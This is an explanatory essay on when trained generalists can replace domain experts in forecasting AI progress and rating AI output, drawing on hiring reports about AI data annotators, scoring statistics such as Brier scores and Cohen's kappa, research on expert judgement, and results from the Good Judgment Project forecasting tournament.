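# When trained generalists can stand in for domain experts in judging AI

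## What judging AI involves and what it means for two judges to match

People judge artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. They forecast its progress, such as the probability that a model will pass a certain test by a certain date, and they rate its output, such as whether a chatbot's legal advice is sound or flawed. Specialists in the relevant field can do both, but they are scarce and expensive. With some selection and training, people from outside the field may also do both well. Whether they match the specialists is mostly an empirical question, though it depends partly on what "match" means.

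Companies that build AI models, and organisations that evaluate them, have to decide whether to hire generalists or domain experts as judges. ChatGPT and its early rivals learned from thousands of workers who wrote sample replies and scored the models' answers. The resulting chatbots sounded clever but remained too unreliable for much real work, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language investigation of the trade, and developers have since spent billions of dollars on professionals. The Decoder's *AI training shifts from clickworkers to experts in physics, biology and engineering* describes the same shift at Scale AI, Toloka and Turing, three firms that supply training data.

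xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the switch abruptly. In September 2025 it laid off at least 500 people from the data annotation team behind its Grok chatbot, as Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators, Business Insider reports* (2025). The company told staff that it was shrinking its team of "generalist AI tutors", and announced that it would expand its specialist tutors by "10X". Scale AI cut a team of generalist contractors that autumn as well, according to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. By March 2026 xAI was advertising for portfolio managers and credit analysts, as described in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). Then in June it paused the hiring of specialists, a turn that Bloomberg Law covered in *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train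 Grok Chatbot* (2026).

Specialists earn more than generalists, though the ranges are wide. Bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors can get hundreds of dollars an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025), and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) puts rates for professionals at $150 an hour or more. Generalists who rated Google's AI started at $16 an hour in September 2025, and more senior "super raters" at $21, according to the Guardian article reproduced in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Some generalists now earn much more. In November 2026 the science writer John Horgan received a recruiting email for a pool of generalists at Mercor, a start-up that supplies contractors to AI developers. The recruiter wrote that most contracts in the field had paid $40 to $70 an hour. In *Should an AI Hater Take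 Cash from an AI Firm?* (2026), Horgan compared that with the $185 to $400 that another firm had offered a mathematician.

Hiring shows what firms believe, but it is poor evidence about who judges better. Data suppliers advertise their experts' impressive CVs, so credentials help them sell whether or not they improve accuracy. Much of the specialists' work is also inventing hard tasks and writing model answers rather than judging. And pay depends about as much on the employer as on skill. According to *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance in early December 2026, while Volga Partners advertised $24. Google's super raters reportedly earned $28 to $32 an hour if the contractor GlobalLogic hired them directly and $18 to $22 if they came through a subcontractor (HR Grapevine, 2025). That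 difference doesn't show that the directly hired raters had better judgement.

### Two tasks and three kinds of judge

Forecasting and rating put different demands on a judge. A forecaster, however well trained, can't look up the answer because it doesn't exist yet. A rater already has the AI system's output and has to spot what is wrong with it. A physician may catch a dangerous dose at a glance but have no special insight into what AI will be able to do in medicine three years from now. So evidence that outsiders forecast well is weak evidence that they rate well, and vice versa.

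A *domain expert*, or specialist, is someone with long training or practice in the field of the question or AI output being judged. Whether someone is an expert therefore depends on the item, so a cardiologist is a domain expert on heart drugs but not on contract law. For forecasts of AI, people can disagree about which field is relevant, since a question about AI and employment belongs to economics at least as much as to computer science. A *credential* is a degree, licence or post that people take as a sign of expertise, though its holder may or may not judge accurately.

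A *trained generalist* is someone without expertise in the field who has been selected for careful judgment, taught it or practised it. Mercor's recruiter described a similar role in the email to Horgan. The pool required no particular credential, but it did require "careful reading, sound judgment, and clear written communication", and applicants took an assessment before entry. The best-known trained generalists are superforecasters, whom tournament organisers pick for their record of accuracy, whatever their field. A *lay rater* has neither expertise in the field nor training in judging.

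One worker can move between these categories within two weeks. 凤凰网 describes a former journalist and content marketer, given the pseudonym Katya, who lost her work to AI and then joined Mercor. On her first project, she wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, ideal answers to them, and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal, which was fairly close to her previous work. That project stopped within days. On the next one, she rated chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English, so the specialist for this work would have been a language teacher, but Katya's preparation was an onboarding call.

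The job title "generalist" is therefore a poor guide to a rater's qualifications, since some people who hold it have passed a demanding test and others have only been given instructions and a time limit. According to Bloomberg reporting quoted in OSNews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked*, contract workers on Google's chatbot had to assess answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise, sometimes in as little as three minutes per answer. If those raters made mistakes, it would be hard to tell how many came from a lack of knowledge and how many from a lack of time. A fair comparison of generalists and experts gives both groups the same time and the same access to reference works, so that differences in working conditions don't affect the result.

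Research has the same problem with labels. Many studies that people cite as tests of "non-experts" tested lay raters, who were members of the public or online platform workers given short instructions and no practice. If lay raters match experts on a task, trained generalists very probably can too. But trained generalists might still succeed where lay raters fail, because selection and training might close the gap, and only an experiment that selects or trains people can test this. Treating a failure by lay raters as a failure by trained generalists is probably the most common mistake in this area.

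### Reference standards and the expert ceiling

To compare two judges, a researcher has to score both against a *reference standard*. For a forecast, the standard is whether the event happens by the given date. It favours neither the expert nor the generalist, but the researcher has to wait for the outcome, and the question has to be precise enough that people agree on the answer afterwards.

A computer can check some AI output mechanically, by running a program to test whether it gives the right result or by verifying a formal proof line by line. 凤凰网 reports that software engineering escaped the reliability problem of the early chatbots because a model could make repeated attempts and get a clear signal after each one. But a mechanical check covers only what it tests for, so code can pass every test and still be insecure or impossible to maintain.

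No such check exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy, and for most professional work researchers rely on a panel of experts instead. AI developers do something similar when they pay professionals to write *rubrics*, lists of criteria that someone else can use to grade an output. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) likens this work to designing a bar exam. A rubric separates deciding what a good answer contains from checking whether a particular answer contains it, tasks that a single expert would otherwise do together. Generalists might be able to do the checking even when they could not have written the rubric.

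Scoring generalists against a panel of experts is much less neutral than scoring them against an outcome. If the experts' verdict defines the right answer, generalists can at best tie with the experts, and a generalist who spots a real error that the panel missed is marked wrong. Studies of this design measure how closely generalists reproduce expert opinion, which is often worth knowing but matches accuracy only to the extent that the experts are right.

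Experts also disagree with one another, and their level of agreement sets the *expert ceiling*, a limit on how far anyone else can be expected to agree with them. Suppose two experts each judge 90% of answers correctly, whether the answers are sound or flawed, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 82% of answers: 81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong. A generalist who is right 85% of the time, again with independent mistakes, will agree with either expert on 78%. That is 22 points below perfect agreement but only four points below the agreement between the two experts.

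A judge can exceed this ceiling. In the same example, a flawless judge would agree with either expert 90% of the time, more often than the experts agree with each other. Experts who learned from the same textbooks may also share mistakes, in which case their agreement overstates their accuracy. Still, readers can't interpret how well outsiders agreed with experts unless the study also reports how well the experts agreed among themselves. Researchers can reduce the noise by combining several experts' judgments into one verdict, which cancels some of their individual errors.

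### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for forecasts is the *Brier score*: the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not, averaged over all questions. Lower is better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and one who gave it 90% scores 0.01. If it fails to happen, the same two forecasts score 0.49 and 0.81. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. (Some tournaments add up the squared gaps for both possible outcomes, which doubles every figure, so scores from different tournaments need checking before anyone compares them.)

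Because errors are squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Take a large set of events of which 70% come true. A forecaster who says 70% each time averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who says 90% each time averages 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, no better than someone who always says 50%. But the overconfident forecaster still scores better than the first on seven questions out of ten, so a handful of questions can easily put the worse forecaster ahead. So can a run of related questions that depend on the same development, as questions about AI progress often do.

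### Scoring a rating

The obvious way to compare two judges' ratings is to measure the share of items on which they agree, but this can mislead badly. Suppose an expert and a generalist each read 100 AI answers. The expert calls 80 sound and 20 flawed. The generalist calls 90 sound, and agrees with the expert on 76 of the sound answers and 6 of the flawed ones. The two judges agree on 82% of the answers, even though the generalist accepts 14 of the 20 that the expert calls flawed.

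| | Expert: sound | Expert: flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist: sound | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| Generalist: flawed | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 82 answers out of 100. But a great deal of that agreement would arise by luck, because both of them call most answers sound. If the generalist had handed out 90 "sound" verdicts at random, the two would have agreed on about 72 sound answers (0.9 × 80) and 2 flawed ones (0.1 × 20), or 74 in all. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts this chance agreement and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over it:

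kappa = (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.31

On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A judge who approved all 100 answers without reading them would have a kappa of 0 but would still agree with the expert 80% of the time, only two points less than the generalist's 82%.

The *miss rate* is the share of seriously flawed outputs that a judge passes as sound. If the expert's 20 flawed answers are all seriously flawed, the generalist, who passed 14 of them, has a miss rate of 70%. Neither the 82% agreement nor the kappa of 0.31 measures this directly. A stricter generalist who agrees with the expert on 66 sound answers and 16 flawed ones also has 82% agreement, with a kappa of about 0.53, but misses only 4 of the 20 flawed answers. However, this judge rejects 14 answers that the expert considered sound.

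Which of the two generalists to hire depends on what the answers are for. A company choosing between two styles of holiday advice might not care. One of Google's raters told the Guardian that she pictured a person who had just learned of a bladder cancer diagnosis "googling what I'm editing", a remark that Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* repeats, and on such an answer a missed error is far worse than a false alarm. (Google replied that raters' feedback helps it measure its systems and does not directly change its models. A measurement with a 70% miss rate would still be a bad one.)

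Raw agreement also shifts with the mix of answers, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. The first generalist misses 70% of flawed answers and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. With those rates, agreement would be about 92% if five in a hundred answers were flawed, but about 63% if half were. As AI models improve and serious errors become rarer, agreement will tend to rise even if no one judges better.

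### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

Studies often conclude that two groups performed alike because a statistical test found no significant difference between them. But a small study may not have been able to detect a difference. Suppose an expert judges 50 answers and is right 80% of the time, while a generalist judges another 50 and is right 70% of the time. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point gap runs from the generalist being about 7 points better to about 27 points worse. The difference is not significant, but the generalist could still be much worse.

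To show that two judges match, a researcher has to choose the largest acceptable gap between them in advance, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. If the acceptable gap is 5 percentage points and both judges are right on exactly 80% of their separate sets, each needs to judge nearly 500 answers to rule out a larger gap. They usually need fewer if both judge the same answers.

The shortage is worse for the miss rate, because only the flawed answers count toward it. The generalist in the table judged 100 answers, but the miss rate of 70% is calculated from only the 20 flawed ones, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 50% to about 85%. A researcher who wants to know whether generalists catch dangerous errors will learn more from a test filled with known errors than from a large random sample of mostly good answers.

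## Theory: when specialist knowledge should improve a judgement

Psychologists who study experts were long divided over how good expert judgement is. Some watched chess masters and fire commanders at work and were impressed. Others compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas and found that the formulas were usually more accurate. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, a sceptic, and Gary Klein, an admirer of experts, tried to reconcile the two views. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert but mostly agreed.

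### Regular environments and good feedback

They concluded that people develop trustworthy intuitions only under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning things a person can observe that have a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have learned those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Confidence doesn't show that these conditions have been met, because unskilled people often feel as sure as skilled ones.

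Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers eventually drew out the cues the nurses were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs in adults, so a careful generalist with a textbook would probably have got those cases wrong.

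Weather forecasters meet the conditions too. Larrick and Feiler's (2015) review, *Expertise in Decision Making*, cites a study in which it rained 90% of the times that forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain. Forecasters make a prediction every day and learn the outcome within a day. Clinical psychologists, by contrast, may never learn whether a diagnosis was right, and in early studies practising clinicians diagnosed no better than psychology students.

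Long-term political forecasts are at the other extreme. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' predictions for about fifteen years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein inferred that the task was impossible because history is too complex to forecast so far ahead.

That inference is the theory's weak point. If experts' failure is the evidence that an environment is unpredictable, no failure can count against the experts. Predictability can instead be measured separately, by fitting a statistical model to the available cues and checking how well it predicts. Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared formulas with human judges. The formulas did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. So in many of these environments the cues had predictive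 value that the professionals didn't fully use. Kahneman and Klein reply that the cues were weak and that the formulas did better because they applied them consistently. This means the professionals did worse partly because they were inconsistent, which practice or averaging might fix.

The theory is also about intuition, whereas a judge of AI usually has time to look things up. Larrick and Feiler point out that people can learn from other people's feedback. Nobody has to discover which mushrooms are poisonous by eating them, since earlier generations did and passed on the results. A toxicologist can therefore be an expert on poisonings she has never seen. But if her knowledge comes from a reference book, a generalist may be able to find it there too.

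### Tasks and professions

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already suggested that the two camps differed because they had studied different experts. Decision researchers mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists mostly studied experts in static fields such as physics.

His evidence was a review of earlier studies, sorted by occupation. Livestock judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, test pilots and accountants did well. Stockbrokers, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts did badly. Experts tended to succeed where outcomes were predictable, feedback was available and the thing they were judging didn't change. A soil sample stays the same during an inspection, but a patient or a market might not. By this standard, expertise is promising for judging an AI system's answer, because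 the text is fixed, but much less so for predicting the future of AI.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, which suggests that occupation is too broad a category for assessing expertise. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is the rule. A financial analyst can value a company sensibly but can't reliably predict changes in its share price, because the price already reflects what other analysts know. Whether to ask a finance expert therefore depends on the specific task.

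Shanteau counted people as experts if their profession recognised them as such. But according to *An introduction to the second edition of the Cambridge Handbook of Expertise*, such people are sometimes no better than novices, even on tasks central to their field. Experts in some professions may therefore have done poorly because those professions are bad at identifying their best members, rather than because skill in them is impossible. This is most likely where feedback is scarce, since colleagues can't tell who is usually right either.

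### Why experts can know more and predict no better

Camerer and Johnson (1991), in *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment*, asked why experts' knowledge often fails to improve their predictions. Hambrick's (1998) summary of the chapter lists several of their examples. In some kinds of clinical assessment, professionals and graduate students were both more accurate than novices, but the professionals were no more accurate than the students. Full-time radiologists were no better than advanced medical students at detecting lesions in abnormal lungs. In such fields, training improved accuracy but further professional experience did not.

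Their explanation is that experts rely on *configural rules*, in which the meaning of one cue depends on another. An admissions officer might give weight to a high test score only if the applicant's grades are also good, whereas a formula would add the two with fixed weights. Configural rules take less effort than weighing everything, and they make better stories. They are also flexible. Six cues can form 15 pairs, so an expert can nearly always find a combination that fits the case at hand, but the same rule may fail on the next case.

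This evidence gives some support for using cheaper judges, but less than it may seem to. Advanced medical students have spent years on medicine, so the radiology result suggests that a junior specialist can replace a senior one and leaves open whether someone from outside medicine could. Nor does a clinician's losing to a formula show that a novice would do as well, because an experienced clinician can lose to a formula and still be much better than anyone without training.

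The tests may also have put the experts at a disadvantage. Grawitch, in *Why Expert Predictions So Often Fail*, argues that much of an expert's skill lies in knowing what to ask next, and that many studies only let experts react to a fixed set of facts. An experiment on skin disease that Larrick and Feiler describe supports him. Trainee doctors diagnosed more accurately when they read a list of the visible symptoms before seeing a photograph, but dermatologists and family doctors did better when they examined the photograph in their usual way, without the list. In an experiment reported in *The moderating effects of problem characteristics*, experts used fewer pieces of information than novices but chose more diagnostic ones and were more accurate, so an expert who ignores most of the evidence may still be using the parts that matter.

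The same paper proposes that experts' lead over novices should be largest on moderately structured problems and smallest at both extremes. This fits the rest of this literature fairly well. Anyone can succeed on very easy problems, and knowledge doesn't help on hopeless ones. A tie between generalists and experts can therefore mean either that both judge well or that both are guessing.

### Bias, noise and missing information

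To make a judge more accurate, we need to know what causes their errors. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) splits forecasting error into three parts. In its example, a researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability that both tosses land heads.

- A forecaster who knows nothing else should always answer 25%. Over many rounds this earns a Brier score of about 0.19.
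- One who sees the first toss answers 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and scores 0.125. This forecaster has more *information*.
- One who wrongly thinks that the coin lands heads 60% of the time always answers 36%, and scores 0.20. This error is *bias*: it pushes in the same direction every time.
- One who sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first also swings between 0% and 50%, but the swings have nothing to do with the outcome. This is *noise*. The score is 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time.

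The full model works on a hidden scale. Let Z\* be the sum of all the signals that bear on an event, which happens if Z\* is above zero, and let Z be a forecaster's reading of those signals. Then:

bias = E[Z] − E[Z\*]

information = Cov(Z, Z\*)

noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z\*)

Here E is the average, Var is the variance and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together. Z\* has a variance of 1, so information runs from 0 (none) to 1 (omniscience).

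Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to a geopolitical forecasting tournament that US intelligence sponsored from 2011 to 2015, using the forecasts that stood 30 days before each question resolved. Some forecasters took a probability tutorial that taught them to start from base rates, average several sources and avoid overconfidence. Some worked in teams that debated their forecasts online. Each year the organisers picked the most accurate 2% as superforecasters and let them work together the next year. The table gives the estimated reduction in the comparison group's Brier score from each part.

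| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial against no tutorial, working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Teams against individuals, all with the tutorial | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters against ordinary trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

The tutorial worked almost entirely by reducing noise, although its designers had meant it to reduce bias. Teamwork helped with all three, and so did selection, but noise was the largest part each time. (The selection row mixes talent with the benefit of having talented teammates, because nobody assigned superforecasters at random.)

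For people forecasting alone without the tutorial, the model attributes about 50% of the removable error to noise, 33% to bias and only 16% to missing information. They could therefore, in principle, have removed most of this error without learning much more about the subject.

Two features of the study probably make generalists look better than they would elsewhere. The organisers spread the questions over subjects from bond yields to Ebola so that specialist knowledge wouldn't matter too much. Overconfidence also counts as noise in the model, although most people would call it a bias, so a tutorial that only persuades people to stop answering 95% will count as reducing noise.

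The study also did not include domain experts, so we can only infer which errors expertise would reduce. Specialists' main advantage should be more information. Their judgements should also be less noisy if they have had years of good feedback. They could be more or less biased than generalists, since a profession can share a false belief. Doctors accepted bloodletting for centuries, and polling more of them would not have corrected the mistake.

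### When a group of generalists beats an expert

Averaging is a cheap way to reduce noise, and a simple formula shows how far it can go. Suppose that several judges each estimate a number, such as the mark out of 100 that an AI-written report deserves. Each judge's error has a part b that all of them share, plus a remainder with variance σ². The remainders of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The average of n judges then has an expected squared error of

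b² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The first term is the shared bias, which averaging does not change. The second is the variance of the averaged remainders. It comes from adding n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by n². As the group grows, only the (1 − ρ)/n part shrinks.

An unbiased expert with σ = 10 has an expected squared error of 100, while an unbiased generalist with σ = 20 has an expected squared error of 400. Averaging the judgements of ten such generalists with ρ = 0.1 reduces the error to 400 × (0.1 + 0.09) = 76, which is lower than the expert's. Averaging six would give 100, the same as the expert.

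If the generalists also share a bias of 8, perhaps because they all find confident prose more convincing than they should, the error of ten rises to 64 + 76 = 140. Adding more generalists reduces the error a little, but never below 64 + 40 = 104, so the single expert is more accurate than any number of them. Correlation can have the same effect without any bias. If ρ = 0.25, the limit for the generalists is 100, and even a thousand of them are slightly less accurate than the expert.

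Experts can be averaged too. Two of these experts reach 75, slightly better than the ten generalists, even if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Which group to hire then depends on pay. At the $16 an hour that Google's raters started on, ten generalists cost about as much as one professional at $150. At the $40 or more that Mercor's recruiter quoted, ten generalists cost more than two professionals.

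The correlation ρ is thus as important as the skill of any one judge, and harder to observe. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model the correlation between judges as a function of five parameters. A company that trains all its generalists with the same instructions may reduce σ but raise ρ, because they all learn the same mistakes.

Averaging can also lose knowledge. Suppose one forecaster in the coin game sees only that the first toss landed heads, and another sees only that the second did. Each correctly answers 50%, and so does their average, although together they know the answer is 100%. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) found that simple averaging of tournament forecasts worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Simple averaging suits people who have roughly the same facts but interpret them inconsistently.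 If each person has different facts, they need to talk, or someone needs a better way to combine their answers.

Taking a majority vote on yes-or-no verdicts can make them less accurate. Suppose nine generalists vote on whether an answer contains a serious error. If each independently spots it 60% of the time, the majority will spot it 73% of the time, but if each spots it only 40% of the time, the majority will spot it just 27% of the time. The company could instead reject any answer that even one rater flags. That would catch 99% of the errors even at the 40% rate, but if each rater also wrongly flags 5% of sound answers, the company would throw out 37% of its good ones. If nobody without medical training could notice the error, neither rule would catch it.

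### Checking an answer and producing one

Generalists who could not write a good answer themselves may still be able to recognise one. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a puzzle that asks for a word connected to *dive*, *light* and *rocket*. Few people find it quickly, but everyone accepts *sky* once they hear it. Grandmasters who would have missed one of Garry Kasparov's moves could see that it was right when someone led them through it. Similarly, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a minute with a pencil.

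In all these cases the answer comes with what the checker needs to test it, but much professional work does not. If a chatbot lists the drugs that a patient should avoid, a generalist can look up each one and confirm that it belongs there. Confirming that the list is complete is as hard as writing it, because an omission leaves nothing to look up and the generalist has to know or rebuild the whole list. Checking is also no easier than doing the work when the only test is to repeat it, as with a judgment about how a court would weigh conflicting precedents.

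People sometimes make mistakes because they skip an easy check. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20. Checking the sum takes seconds, yet about half of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave the wrong answer, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective universities. Training could plausibly fix this error, since the students had the knowledge and didn't use it.

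Seeing an answer first can also distort the check. In experiments on *anchoring*, people first consider a number and then make their own estimate. Asking whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, rather than $30,000, can be expected to raise people's estimates by about $35,000, half the difference between the two figures. A rater who reads the AI system's answer before forming a view is in a similar position. Since every rater reads the same answer, they may all lean the same way, and averaging their judgements can't remove a bias they share.

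### What the evidence should show

If these theories are right, selected and practised generalists should match experts on forecasts about public events a few months ahead, where anyone can get the facts and forecasters soon learn whether they were right. Most of the generalists' gains should come from lower noise. On forecasts many years ahead, the two groups should perform similarly because neither is very accurate.

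Good feedback helps whoever receives it, specialist or generalist. The neonatal nurses became better than any outsider because only they had received it. Generalists should catch up where they can get the same feedback and where the cues take weeks rather than years to learn.

When rating, generalists should do about as well as experts if the flaw is visible on the page or a reference work would expose it, provided they have time to check and do so. They should do badly on errors that only someone trained in the field would suspect, such as some errors in medical answers. Varying the number of raters would test this directly. If generalists miss errors through carelessness, and each catches more than half, the miss rate under majority voting should fall steadily as the panel grows, but it should hardly change if they all lack the same piece of knowledge.

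## Forecasting tournaments on world events

In the 1980s, well-regarded analysts disagreed so much about how the cold war was going and what would come next that Philip Tetlock wondered what the word "expert" could mean (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He began scoring experts' predictions and later ran much larger contests with volunteers. Although these tournaments are the best-known evidence that generalists can out-forecast experts, most of them compared volunteers with other volunteers. Few studies have included real specialists, and in those the gaps between specialists and generalists are small.

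### Tetlock's experts and the "dilettantes"

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers forecasts by 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. A typical question offered three possible futures, such as faster growth, slower growth or about the same, and the expert gave a probability for each. The popular summary of the book is that experts did no better than chance, which here means giving each future a probability of one-third, as someone who knew nothing could do.

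Kokotajlo (2019) reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that many of the experts did worse than random guessing. All of them did worse than simple rules, including one that extended the recent trend in each case.

But the popular summary averages over very different experts. Tetlock scored them on *calibration* (whether events they called 70% likely happened 70% of the time) and *discrimination* (whether they gave higher probabilities to the events that did happen). The best were "foxes", who drew on many ideas and doubted their own forecasts, and the worst were "hedgehogs", who confidently explained everything with one big theory. How experts thought mattered more than whether they specialised in the country in question.

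According to the summary, experts also did no better than "dilettantes". In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the research consultancy Arb found that these dilettantes were experts too, with PhDs, who were forecasting outside their own area. Tetlock doesn't define the word until the last appendix. Undergraduates did far worse than either group. Kahneman and Klein's gloss, that the experts were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers, is therefore stronger than the main comparison supports. Specialists on a region seem to gain little over specialists on another, but both know a lot more than students. Since nobody in the study had been selected or trained as a forecaster, its results don't show how trained generalists would have done.

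Experts have also forecast well in intelligence work. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, extracted 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports. About 2,000 used words such as "likely" that they could convert into probabilities. Those forecasts had very good calibration and discrimination, and the analysts were, if anything, underconfident. Some of the forecasts may have been easy, since analysts and their clients choose what the reports cover, whereas Tetlock set his own questions. Still, this record is hard to reconcile with the idea that political experts are just guessing.

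### The Good Judgment Project

IARPA, a research agency that serves US intelligence, ran the 2011 to 2015 tournament that Satopää and colleagues analysed. Five university-based teams competed, and Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winner, the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, which had 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their answers at any time.

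The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. They needed a degree and had to take about two hours of tests, and nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate training. According to *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), they knew more about politics than the general population, and those who knew the most tended to forecast best. They were generalists in that nobody picked them for knowing about a particular country, such as Italy, but they weren't ordinary members of the public.

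The project randomly assigned people to take the probability tutorial of about 45 minutes or skip it, and to work alone or in a team. After the first year it put the 60 best forecasters, the top 2%, into five teams of superforecasters. The table shows average Brier scores in the second year on questions open for at least a month. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 2, so the figures here are half of theirs.

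| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| In teams, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle two weeks, trained people working alone had error scores 8% lower than untrained people working alone. Trained teams scored 22% lower than trained individuals, and superforecasters scored 32% lower than trained teams. Superforecasters therefore had about half the error of untrained individuals. These proportions are close to those from the bias, information and noise model in the previous section. Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as untrained individuals were in the last.

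Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so the groups in the table didn't face exactly the same set. Mellers and colleagues corrected for this by standardising scores within each question, and still found that all three steps helped. The effect of selection is harder to isolate because superforecasters also put in much more effort, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. That effort would help most near the end of a question, when someone who has stopped reading the news falls behind. But superforecasters were already well ahead in the first week, so effort probably isn't the whole explanation.

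The superforecasters were not just lucky. Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next, whereas only about 2% would have if the rankings were pure luck. Being in an elite team must have helped them, but among forecasters in general the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was still 0.65. An organisation that scores its forecasters for a year can therefore expect to learn something about who will be good the year after.

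The training had less to do with politics than one might expect. In a later year, forecasters who had taken the course marked which of its principles they had used in each explanation. Only one went with significantly better accuracy: comparison classes, which means asking how often similar events have happened before. By then the course also taught some political science, but forecasters who cited it did no better. (This is only a correlation. People may have used comparison classes on the questions where they work.)

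A comparison class can also mislead. In September 2011 the project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as time passed. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72, about what a 15% forecast gets when the event happens. Untrained people working alone did slightly better, at 0.66. The initial 20% may still have been a good forecast, even though the event happened.

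### The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%

In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported a leaked finding that the tournament's best amateurs had outperformed intelligence analysts, who could read classified material, by about 30%. The figure soon became a standard argument for generalists. Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, cites an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues as evidence for it. That paper can't have been Ignatius's source, because it covers forecasts made from August 2013 to May 2014. Leech and Yagudin searched the literature and found no other evidence for the claim.

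Goldstein and colleagues compared the project with a prediction market inside the US intelligence community. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. The analysts' market had an average Brier score of 0.23, and the project's best method had 0.15, about 35% lower.

That method did a lot more than collect people's opinions. It took recent forecasts from a selection of volunteers, gave more weight to those with good records, relevant expertise and promising psychological test results, and then *extremised* the answer, meaning that it moved the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. A simple formula of this kind is

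log(P / (1 − P)) = a × Σ wᵢ log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

where pᵢ is each person's probability, wᵢ is that person's weight, the weights add up to 1, and a is greater than 1. If everyone says 70% and a = 2, the combined forecast P is about 84%.

Extremising a group's forecasts, which means moving them further from 50%, can make sense when people hold different pieces of evidence, like the two forecasters in the coin game who had each seen a different toss. Suppose that events the group calls 70% likely happen 85% of the time. Leaving the forecasts at 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.150. Extremising them to 84% lowers the score to about 0.128, a 15% improvement, without anyone in the group learning anything new.

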